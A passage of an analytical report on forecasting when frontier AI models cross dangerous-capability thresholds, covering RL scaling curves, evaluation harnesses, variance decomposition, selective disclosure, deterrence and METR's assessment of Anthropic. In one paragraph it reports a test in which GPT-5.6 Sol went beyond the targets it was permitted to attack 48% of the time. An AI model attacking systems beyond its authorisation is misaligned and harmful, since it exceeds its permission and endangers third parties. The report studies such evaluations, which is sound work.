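|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Large | Mostly |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 53.9% | Large | No, it kept rising |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 70.0% | Small | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 56.3% | Small | Yes |
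| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Small | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Small | Yes |

To check whether the boundary was stable, the team divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. On the four stable benchmarks, at least about 96% of the new models fell below the boundary, close to the intended 98%. Most of the extra models the team tested, released as late as March 2026, also fell below it. The main exceptions were in mathematics.

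A second analysis, which holds the number of parameters fixed at 13 billion, shows most clearly how much progress can differ between skills. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the boundary rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Post-training doesn't account for all of this increase, because developers also pretrained later models of that size on more text. Even so, an analyst who had used the 2022 boundary to forecast the latest one on MATH Level 5 would have been wrong by about 90 percentage points.

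This method estimates only the top of the range, so it doesn't supply a standard deviation for the threshold formula. An outsider with a decent compute estimate can still use it to say that a model is unlikely to beat a certain score on a knowledge test, whatever its developer does after pretraining. The evidence for closed frontier models is thinner. When Zhang and colleagues plotted public results for such models, models with more compute tended to score higher on GPQA Diamond, but they saw no such pattern on two mathematics tests.

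Cyberattack skills are probably more like mathematics. A program can automatically check whether an exploit works, just as it can check a numerical answer, so the skill is easy to train with RL. Knowledge of biology looks more like MMLU-Pro, where the base model matters more. If so, not knowing the post-training plan adds more error to an outsider's forecast of cyberattack skills than to a forecast of biology knowledge.

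### Extrapolating a reinforcement learning run

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, tried to make RL as predictable as pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on it. Their curve for the average pass rate $R$ after RL compute $C$ is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

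Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems. They fitted a curve to the pass rates from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to forecast the rest of the run. The forecast matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A larger mixture-of-experts model also followed its forecast from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three repeats of a smaller run gave pass-rate ceilings that agreed to within about two percentage points.

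A developer with these curves has an advantage over outsiders, partly because the ceiling depends on details that outsiders wouldn't think to ask about. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, though with the team's finished recipe the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Allowing the model to write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. Some recipes that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a leaked early result could mislead forecasters.

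Knowing the budget also matters, and how much depends on where the run is on its curve. If an outsider knows the curve but knows the RL compute only to within a tenfold range centred on $C_{\text{mid}}$, they can say only that the model will have made between 24% and 76% of the possible gain when $B = 1$, or between 9% and 91% when $B = 2$, which is roughly the value for the team's own recipe. If the whole range lies well past the midpoint, where the curve is nearly flat, the uncertainty about compute hardly affects the forecast.

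But the developer may not know where the curve flattens. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling until a run is long enough to approach it. For shorter runs they used a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The line and the S-curve are hard to tell apart at first, as in this example with $B = 1$, where the line touches the S-curve at the curve's midpoint.

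| RL compute relative to $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Share of possible gain, S-curve | Share of possible gain, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 85% |
| 10 | 91% | 108% |

The best forecasts by Khatri and colleagues covered two- to threefold increases in training compute. OpenAI's increase from o1 to o3 was more than tenfold, and over a range that large, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve.

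Cheng and colleagues found the same ambiguity in practice. They studied two RL runs that started from the same Qwen base model and differed only in their mix of training problems. Both shapes fitted the first 200 steps of each run almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely. The other run, which included some coding problems, levelled off as the S-curve predicted, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

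Forecasts were also much less reliable outside the subject used for training. They stayed accurate up to twice the compute for mathematics and average scores, but were erratic on coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had tested mainly on problems like those in training and left multi-step agent tasks for future work. A developer training a model to write software may therefore predict its coding scores well and still be surprised by how good it has become at breaking into networks.

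Outside language models, forecasts have had mixed results. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested forecasts in a game called Craftax and found that no single straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the best use of compute throughout training. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a more flexible formula and claims that it extrapolates accurately for another game and for how a model's error rate changes as it reasons for longer. Those tests were easier than forecasting a run in advance because they used results that other researchers had already published.

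Tests before RL can also miss skills that RL will bring out. Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes led the model to make correct moves it had almost never made before. It also reinforced some wrong moves. A developer that tests for a dangerous skill only before RL could find no sign of it and wrongly conclude that the final model will lack it.

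### One model, two harnesses

Even after post-training, a model's score depends on the harness, the software that presents a test to the model and passes its answers back. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported two best scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

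The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a conversation that has grown too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

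| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the choice of harness changed the score by 36 points, more than four times the typical error in the best backtest by Pimpale and colleagues. With a pass mark of 80%, the same model would have failed on one harness and passed on the other. Reasoning effort affected scores a great deal on the Standard harness but hardly at all on the other. On the Standard harness, the model even did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't give a reason, but perhaps the model wrote more of its thinking into the notes when it had no hidden reasoning.

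Post-training probably explains the difference. Money doesn't, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the company trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and deploys them the same way. At the time, the official harness discarded the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

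An outsider who read that post in July knew which settings mattered but could still have underestimated Astra. If scores are treated as success rates, the two settings multiplied Sol's odds of success by about four. Multiplying the odds for Astra's 62.7% by four gives 87%, well short of the actual result. The comparison is rough because the Sol figures come from the public games and the Astra figures from a semi-private set.

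Mixing harnesses can also distort a trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had itself published. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like gain was about 55 points, not 92. That is still a very large improvement, but an analyst who extrapolated from the larger figure would have based the next forecast on an inflated gain.

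ARC Prize now reports both results because they have different uses. Using the same harness for every model makes comparisons between companies fairer. The better score is usually the relevant one for a capability threshold, since someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to choose the worse setup.

### Which version crosses the threshold

The version of a model that a developer tests for dangerous skills can differ from the one it sells. Testers may switch off the safeguards that make the product refuse requests, give the model specialist software, and let it work for days. An ordinary subscriber, whose model refuses advanced cyber requests, would have no practical way to repeat Astra's 29-hour browser attack. The model may therefore reach a danger threshold in testing that the public version does not.

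Published figures don't always make it obvious which version of a model was tested. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. But Sol was tested "without production safeguards", so an analyst can't use the 48% to estimate how often the product would do it.

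An outsider who forecasts from public scores can allow for this by adding the expected advantage of the developer's setup, $\delta$, to the median, and its uncertainty, $\sigma_\delta$, to the error bar:

$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - \mu - \delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}}\right).$$

Take a pass mark of 80%, a median forecast of 55% for the public version, and the backtest's standard deviation of 8.2 points.

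| Assumption about the developer's setup | Error bar (points) | Probability of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the public version | 8.2 | 0.1% |
| Exactly 15 points better | 8.2 | 11% |
| 15 points better on average, with a standard deviation of 10 | 12.9 | 22% |

The 15 and the 10 are assumptions, but not extreme ones, given that better scaffolding added 29 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. The developer knows what its setup adds because it can test the model with and without it. Knowing the average advantage raises the outsider's figure from 0.1% to 11%, and not knowing the exact advantage doubles it.

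A regulator concerned about ordinary misuse by customers needs the probability for the public version. The version without safeguards matters more if the concern is theft of the model or harm caused by the company's own agents during internal use.

The public version can also improve after the developer has finished testing it. Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a wide range of people can build enhancements for a model once they have access to it. These people don't need the developer's training records, and the developer has no plan from which to predict what they will build.

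## Combining the unknowns into one probability

An outside analyst has none of these records but still has to give one probability. Giving each missing record its own error and combining the errors overstates the total error, because several of the records contain the same information.

### Records that overlap

A model's loss depends only on the product of compute and efficiency, so an analyst who already knows the loss can forecast the model's abilities little better by also knowing its chip count or architecture.

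Suppose that not knowing the compute adds a standard deviation of 3.2 index points, and not knowing the efficiency adds 2.4. Together they add $\sqrt{3.2^2 + 2.4^2} = 4$ points, which is the error from not knowing the loss. An analyst who enters compute, efficiency and loss as three separate unknowns therefore counts the same 4 points twice.

A late checkpoint test also overlaps with the loss, though less completely, because the score depends on both how low the loss has fallen and which skills the training data produced at that loss. If uncertainty about the loss contributes an error of 4 points, and the link from loss to capability, which depends on the data, contributes 3, the base model's ability is uncertain by $\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 5$ points. Learning the loss cuts this to 3. A checkpoint test accurate to within 3 points (counting both sampling noise and extrapolation) cuts it to about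 2.6, and learning the loss after that lowers it only to 2.1.

### A worked example

This example uses a threshold 5.5 points above the outsider's median forecast, which is about five months of progress at 14 ECI points a year. All the inputs are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and the errors are assumed to be independent.

| Source of error | Standard deviation (points) | Variance |
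|---|---|---|
| Final loss (compute and efficiency together) | 4 | 16 |
| Data-dependent link from loss to capability | 3 | 9 |
| Post-training | 4 | 16 |
| Shared error | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 7.1 | 50 |

Variances of independent errors add, so the total error bar is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1 points. The threshold formula then gives a 22% chance of crossing. Counting compute and efficiency again on top of the loss would raise that to 25%. Adding the standard deviations instead of the variances is a mistake, and it would give an error bar of 14 points and a 35% chance.

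A developer that knows the loss, the data link and the effect of post-training has only the shared error of 3 points left. If its median is the same as the outsiders', it should give a 3% chance of crossing the threshold. But its records will usually change its median too. If they show that the model is 4.5 points stronger than outsiders think, it should give a 37% chance.

It is tempting to conclude from the 3% that better information makes the model look safer. It doesn't, on average. The outsider's variance of 50 consists of 9 that nobody can remove and 41 that the records would settle, so the developer's median will differ from the outsider's by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{41}$, or 6.4 points. Divide the possible differences into five equally likely groups and take the middle of each:

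| Developer's median minus outsider's (points) | Developer's probability of crossing |
|---|---|
| −8.2 | under 0.1% |
| −3.4 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 3% |
| +3.4 | 24% |
| +8.2 | 82% |

These five probabilities average 22%, the same as the outsider's. In general,

$$P(\text{cross}) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{cross} \mid \text{records})\big].$$

An analyst who expects the records to raise the probability on average already has a reason to raise it before seeing them. The records are useful because they separate the five cases. An outsider has to give 22% every time, while the developer would give less than 5% just over half the time and more than 50% about one time in five.

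### What one record is worth

How much a record narrows the error bar depends on what the analyst already has.

| Record | Error bar if learned first | Error bar if learned last |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 7.1 → 5.8 | 5.0 → 3.0 |
| Data-dependent link | 7.1 → 6.4 | 4.2 → 3.0 |
| Effect of post-training | 7.1 → 5.8 | 5.0 → 3.0 |

Learning the loss removes 16 units of variance regardless of what else is known. Error bars scale with the square root of the variance, so the same reduction narrows them more when less variance remains. A company that doesn't want to publish its loss could therefore truthfully say that the number would narrow outsiders' error bars by only 1.2 points, while a regulator that already had all the other information could truthfully say 2 points.

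So it is better to compare records by variance, as long as they don't overlap. The share of variance that would disappear on learning a set of inputs $u$ is called a Sobol' index:

$$c(u) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_u]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the quantity to forecast and $X_u$ are the inputs in the set. For the loss it is 16/50, or 32%. When inputs depend on one another, though, these indices no longer work as percentages of variance explained, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out. The checkpoint test from earlier has an index of 37% by itself. The test and the loss together have an index of 41%, far below the sum of 69%.

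Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, study a way to divide the credit. It comes from game theory, where the Shapley value splits a payoff among players who earned it together. For $d$ inputs, the share of input $i$ is

$$Sh_i = \sum_{u \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|u|!\,(d-|u|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[c(u \cup \{i\}) - c(u)\big].$$

The bracketed term is what input $i$ adds to a set of inputs the analyst already knows, and the fractions average this over every order of learning them. The shares are never negative, and they add up to one when all the inputs are included. For the loss and the checkpoint test, the shares are 18% and 23%, which add up to the correct 41%.

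Under this division, two inputs that are functions of each other get equal shares, according to *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016). Loss and effective compute are such a pair when the curve is known exactly, so each would get half the credit even though either one alone would be enough. An input can also get credit merely for correlating with something important, which *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls undesirable.

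A regulator deciding what to ask for next can calculate how much each remaining record would add to the ones it already has, and ask for the one that adds most. The average over all orders isn't really the right quantity for this decision, because the regulator knows which records it has.

### Changing the assumptions

Some of the evidence for these error bars is in percentage points and must be roughly converted to ECI points. During 2025, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath rose by 26 to 48 percentage points. If the ECI rose by its usual 14 points that year, one ECI point corresponded to about 2 to 3.5 percentage points on those tests.

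With that conversion, the error from not knowing the data mixture is about 1 index point for a general benchmark and up to 6 for a narrow skill. The error from not knowing the loss can be 3 points with good evidence about the chips and 8 with only secondhand reports. Nobody has published a spread for post-training. A range of 2 to 8 points seems reasonable, because post-training hardly moved the best scores on some knowledge tests, but a forecaster who missed the arrival of reasoning models would have been 8 points too low after a year.

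Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts still missed when they used models' actual general scores, and those misses convert to a shared error of 2 to 4 points. That range may be too low for current models, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. The table therefore goes up to 8 points.

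| Assumption changed | Outsider's error bar | Outsider's probability | Developer's probability, same median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 22% | 3% |
| Loss: 3 or 8 | 6.6 or 9.9 | 20% or 29% | 3% |
| Data link: 1 or 6 | 6.5 or 8.8 | 20% or 27% | 3% |
| Post-training: 2 or 8 | 6.2 or 9.9 | 19% or 29% | 3% |
| Shared error: 2 or 8 | 6.7 or 10.2 | 21% or 30% | 0.3% or 25% |
| All four low or all four high | 4.2 or 15.1 | 10% or 36% | 0.3% or 25% |
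| Threshold 3 or 8 points away | 7.1 | 34% or 13% | 16% or 0.4% |

No single error bar moves the outsider's probability outside the range of 19% to 30%. Moving the threshold by 2.5 points, about two months of progress, changes the probability more than any single error bar does. An analyst with limited time should therefore probably focus on estimating the median accurately and reading the threshold's wording carefully.

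The developer's probability depends heavily on the shared error. If that error is 8 points, a developer with every record and an unchanged median would estimate 25% and an outsider 30%, so access to the company's records would resolve little of the uncertainty.

The total of 7.1 also looks large compared with forecasters' actual misses. The best backtest by Pimpale and colleagues missed by 8.2 percentage points, which converts to between 2.4 and 4.4 index points. The 12-point miss in the survey of 421 forecasters converts to between 3.5 and 6.5. Error bars of 2.4 to 6.5 index points would put the chance of crossing between 1% and 20%. Those forecasts covered general benchmarks and fairly short periods, so a wider bar is defensible for a dangerous skill, but 22% is on the high side for an ordinary model. The errors may also partly cancel, which would make actual misses smaller than the total.

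### Errors that move together

If the errors for loss and post-training have correlation $\rho$, the total variance changes by $2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$, which is $32\rho$ in this example. A correlation of 0.5 raises the outsider's error bar to 8.1 points and the probability to 25%, while a correlation of −0.5 lowers them to 5.8 points and 17%.

A company's results in pretraining and post-training, relative to expectations, could be positively or negatively correlated. A company with better researchers than outsiders realise will probably do better than expected at both stages, and a stronger base model also gains more from the same post-training. But a company can also move effort from one stage to the other, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, which pushes the correlation towards negative.

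The sign of the correlation matters even more for how much the loss record reduces uncertainty. If the correlation is positive, a surprisingly low loss is also evidence of successful post-training, and learning the loss cuts the error bar from 8.1 to 5.5 points. If it is negative, a surprisingly low loss suggests less successful post-training, which partly offsets the gain, and learning the loss cuts the error bar only from 5.8 to 5.5 points.

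A bell curve may also be the wrong shape. The earlier trend forecast for Anthropic's index had a narrow error bar of 1.5 points, and Mythos Preview landed 3.6 standard deviations above the median, based on the chart reading in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. A bell curve produces a result at least that high about once in 6,000 forecasts, so a wrong curve is a far more likely explanation than bad luck.

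A Student's t distribution has fatter tails than a bell curve, so it gives more probability to very large surprises. The table compares the two, using four degrees of freedom for the t distribution and the example's standard deviation of 7.1 points for both.

| Distance to threshold (points) | Bell curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 22% | 17% |
| 15 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
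| 25 | 0.02% | 0.4% |

Fat tails make the nearby threshold less likely, because a curve with more extreme results must also have more results near the middle to keep the same standard deviation. They matter for thresholds that look remote, such as 25 points, where the choice of curve changes the probability about eighteenfold. Nobody has enough data on frontier models to choose between the curves.

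### When the developer chooses what to publish

So far the outsider's median has been as likely to be too low as too high, but this changes when the company selects what outsiders see.

Suppose that a company publishes its internal forecast whenever it is lower than the outsiders' and otherwise stays silent. In the worked example, publication should cut an outsider's estimate to about 0.5%, and silence should raise it to 43%. Real companies are less predictable, and also have commercial reasons to withhold reassuring results. If the company withholds half of its reassuring results, silence should raise the estimate only to 29%. An analyst who ignores the silence stays at 22%, which is too low in both cases. If a company advertises its strongest results to win customers, silence instead suggests weaker results. The analyst has to decide which incentive applies to the skill in question, and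 the answer could easily differ between mathematics and hacking.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

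The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97, and would not have known that the company considered two within reach. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

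Unreleased models cause a similar bias even without careful wording. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier system card put Anthropic's recent rate of improvement at about 1.7 times the old one, and that adding newer internal models raised this to about 1.9. The old rate was about 15.6 points a year on the company's index, so the difference is about three points a year. Adding that to the median in the worked example raises the probability from 22% to 37%. The 95% interval around the newer estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

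Anthropic's reasons for withholding evidence also suggest that outsiders will tend to underestimate its next model. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reason is sensible, but a company that follows it will hold back the methods that worked best, and outsiders can't correct the resulting bias by widening their error bars.

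### What a rival government would do with 22%

A government worried about another country's model eventually has to act on its estimate or wait. If a false alarm costs $F$ and a missed crossing costs $M$, acting has the lower expected cost when

$$P(\text{cross}) > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If missing a crossing is four times as bad as a false alarm, the government should act when it puts the probability of a crossing above 20%. Its estimate in the worked example is 22%, so it would act in every situation like that one. With a 25% cut-off, it would act in none of them. The table shows the results for 100 such situations, alongside the results for a government that has the developer's records and uses the 20% cut-off.

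| | Outsider, 20% cut-off | Outsider, 25% cut-off | With the developer's records, 20% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 78 | 0 | 12 |
| Missed crossings | 0 | 22 | 2 |

A small change in how serious an outside forecaster considers each kind of error can change which kind it makes. With the developer's records, it would make far fewer errors of both kinds. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because an error bar of 7.1 points corresponds to about six months of progress at the usual rate, and the model could easily cross the threshold before the evidence arrives.

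Within one country, a regulator might get most of this benefit without reading the records itself. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes giving AI forecasting systems read-only access, in a sealed environment, to each company's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would release only the probabilities of specified dangerous events, with sealed explanations for the regulator, and a high enough probability would trigger oversight or a pause. Abaluck acknowledges that companies might hide information from such a system, and he wants evidence that inside forecasts beat public ones before anyone relies on the inside forecasts.

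A rival government has no such arrangement, and under one prominent proposal it would make this decision with the option of using bombs or malware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals therefore have to act on a forecast, whereas a state under nuclear deterrence retaliates after an attack that it can hardly miss.

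Critics have concentrated on that forecast. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, compute and data centres are unreliable proxies for progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing ahead. They might also miss a new architecture that needed few chips. The article cites DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior US policymakers. The worked example supports this criticism. Perfect surveillance of a rival's chips would remove only the 3.2-point error for compute. The error bar would narrow from 7.1 to 6.3 points and, with the same median, the probability would fall from 22% to 19%.

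The article also describes how uncertainty could compound. Each side knows that the other may strike because of a mistaken estimate, which is a reason to strike first. Each also has a reason to spread false information that understates its progress, so the selective disclosure would be deliberate. Better spying would make the estimates more precise, but the same access could let a state steal the methods and speed up its own project.

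The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the regime's red lines are unclear, that states could not monitor them, and that sabotage would probably not stop a rival's progress. West Point's Modern War Institute questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely with or without a doctrine. They argue for measures to stabilise that situation. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks governments could simply decline to take part. It doesn't narrow the estimates, although *Superintelligence Strategy* does call for ways to tell destabilising projects from ordinary uses of a data centre.

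*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable to deterrence, and describes it as especially important if there is substantial evidence that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. In the worked example, evidence that strong exists in about one case in five. In those cases, the developer's own probability is around 82%, while the outside forecasters' probability is 22%.

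## What outsiders learn when a developer shares its records

No developer has given an outsider all of its records and asked for the probability that its next model will cross a threshold. METR came closest when it studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It wanted to know how fast the company's models were improving, how much of any speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, and whether anything was likely to slow progress. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

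The assessment measured the general pace of improvement, so a regulator can't use it to determine whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon. But anyone extending a trend line needs to know that pace, and outsiders had been arguing about Anthropic's since Mythos Preview.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, which covered many topics but not the most sensitive ones. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked that person's work.

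Anthropic could decline any request, and declined a few because it considered the information too sensitive. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety. METR worked only from records and interviews. As Brinsa notes, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it had the models' scores but could not rerun the tests.

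The middle column below follows METR's own summary, which Zvi reproduces. Anthropic redacted the detailed list.

| Record that outsiders lack | What METR had | What the public version gives |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Figures for many areas of training | The conclusion that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration |
| Efficiency, and results of pretraining and reinforcement learning | Past gains in algorithms, data efficiency and use of the chips; measures of model strength | Little, because Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress and some key intermediate measures |
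| Test scores | Results for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers | Growth of the general index, with unreleased models included |
| Plans and forecasts | Forecasts of a future model's metrics; analysis of possible bottlenecks | METR's conclusion about bottlenecks, without the details |
| AI's effect on research | Staff surveys, interviews, code output, spending on AI agents | Summaries and some remarks from staff |

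METR therefore saw at least part of almost every record an outside forecaster would ask for. The data mixture may be an exception, since the summary mentions data efficiency but not the sources or filters.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

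### The result

METR estimates that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The system card's estimate of about 1.7 did not include the newest unreleased models.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. With models from every developer included, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

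METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that the public can't see. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The table shows how this range changes a forecast, using the earlier rate of 15.6 index points a year.

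| Pace relative to the earlier rate | Rise in six months (points) | Time to gain 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no acceleration) | 7.8 | 11.5 months |
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 10.1 | 8.9 months |
| 1.7 (system card) | 13.3 | 6.8 months |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate from the index) | 14.8 | 6.1 months |
| 3.0 (METR's high figure) | 23.4 | 3.8 months |

So after eleven weeks with the company's data, the expected date for a threshold 15 points away could still be anywhere from under four months to almost nine months off. METR did not describe its range of 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval, but if we treat it as one, a six-month forecast has a standard deviation of about five points, which is more than the shared error of two to four points that the backtests suggested.

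More time with the same records might not have narrowed the range much. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. In the end, it saw no significant limit from algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but was not confident. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming less useful as they saturated, and two weeks later Kinniment and colleagues reported the same kind of difficulty with public models.

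The access did make METR confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. An outsider could hardly have established this, because public estimates of Anthropic's compute vary widely.

METR was less sure what had caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for a majority of it by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, which discouraged people from trying some experiments, and that with AI's help they now tested many more. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share either.

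### Anthropic's public account

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). That version described research as significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The two organisations measured slightly different things. Anthropic was comparing its research with what it could do without AI, as Benzinga (2026) explained at the time, whereas METR's headline figure compares the present with an earlier period. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. Progress is therefore $2/1.2$, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would be without AI.

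On those numbers, "not yet by a factor of 2" could be literally true, though the calculation ignores any help AI already gave in the earlier period, and accounting for that would raise the 1.7. But a forecaster who read Anthropic's sentence as a statement about the trend would have underestimated the slope. METR, which had seen the private version, also thought the public one gave too low a figure overall.

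METR had been harsher about the previous risk report, from February. In its review that May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the other evidence was not public, including the company's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. A reader without access could have seen that the argument was weak, but not whether Anthropic had better evidence for it.

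### What outsiders had expected

In spring 2026, outsiders had several explanations for the jump at Mythos Preview. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that it might be a fluke, since a single model should barely move the trend and Anthropic had been behind on the index. Another possibility was an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that the model was about five times larger. Forecasting AI Futures similarly warned that the jump might be temporary if Anthropic's compute had risen above its trend.

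METR's access let it rule out the compute explanation. Scores from newer unreleased models also made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. But METR could not rule out that Anthropic had been catching up. It says its estimate may be too high, partly because the company may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025.

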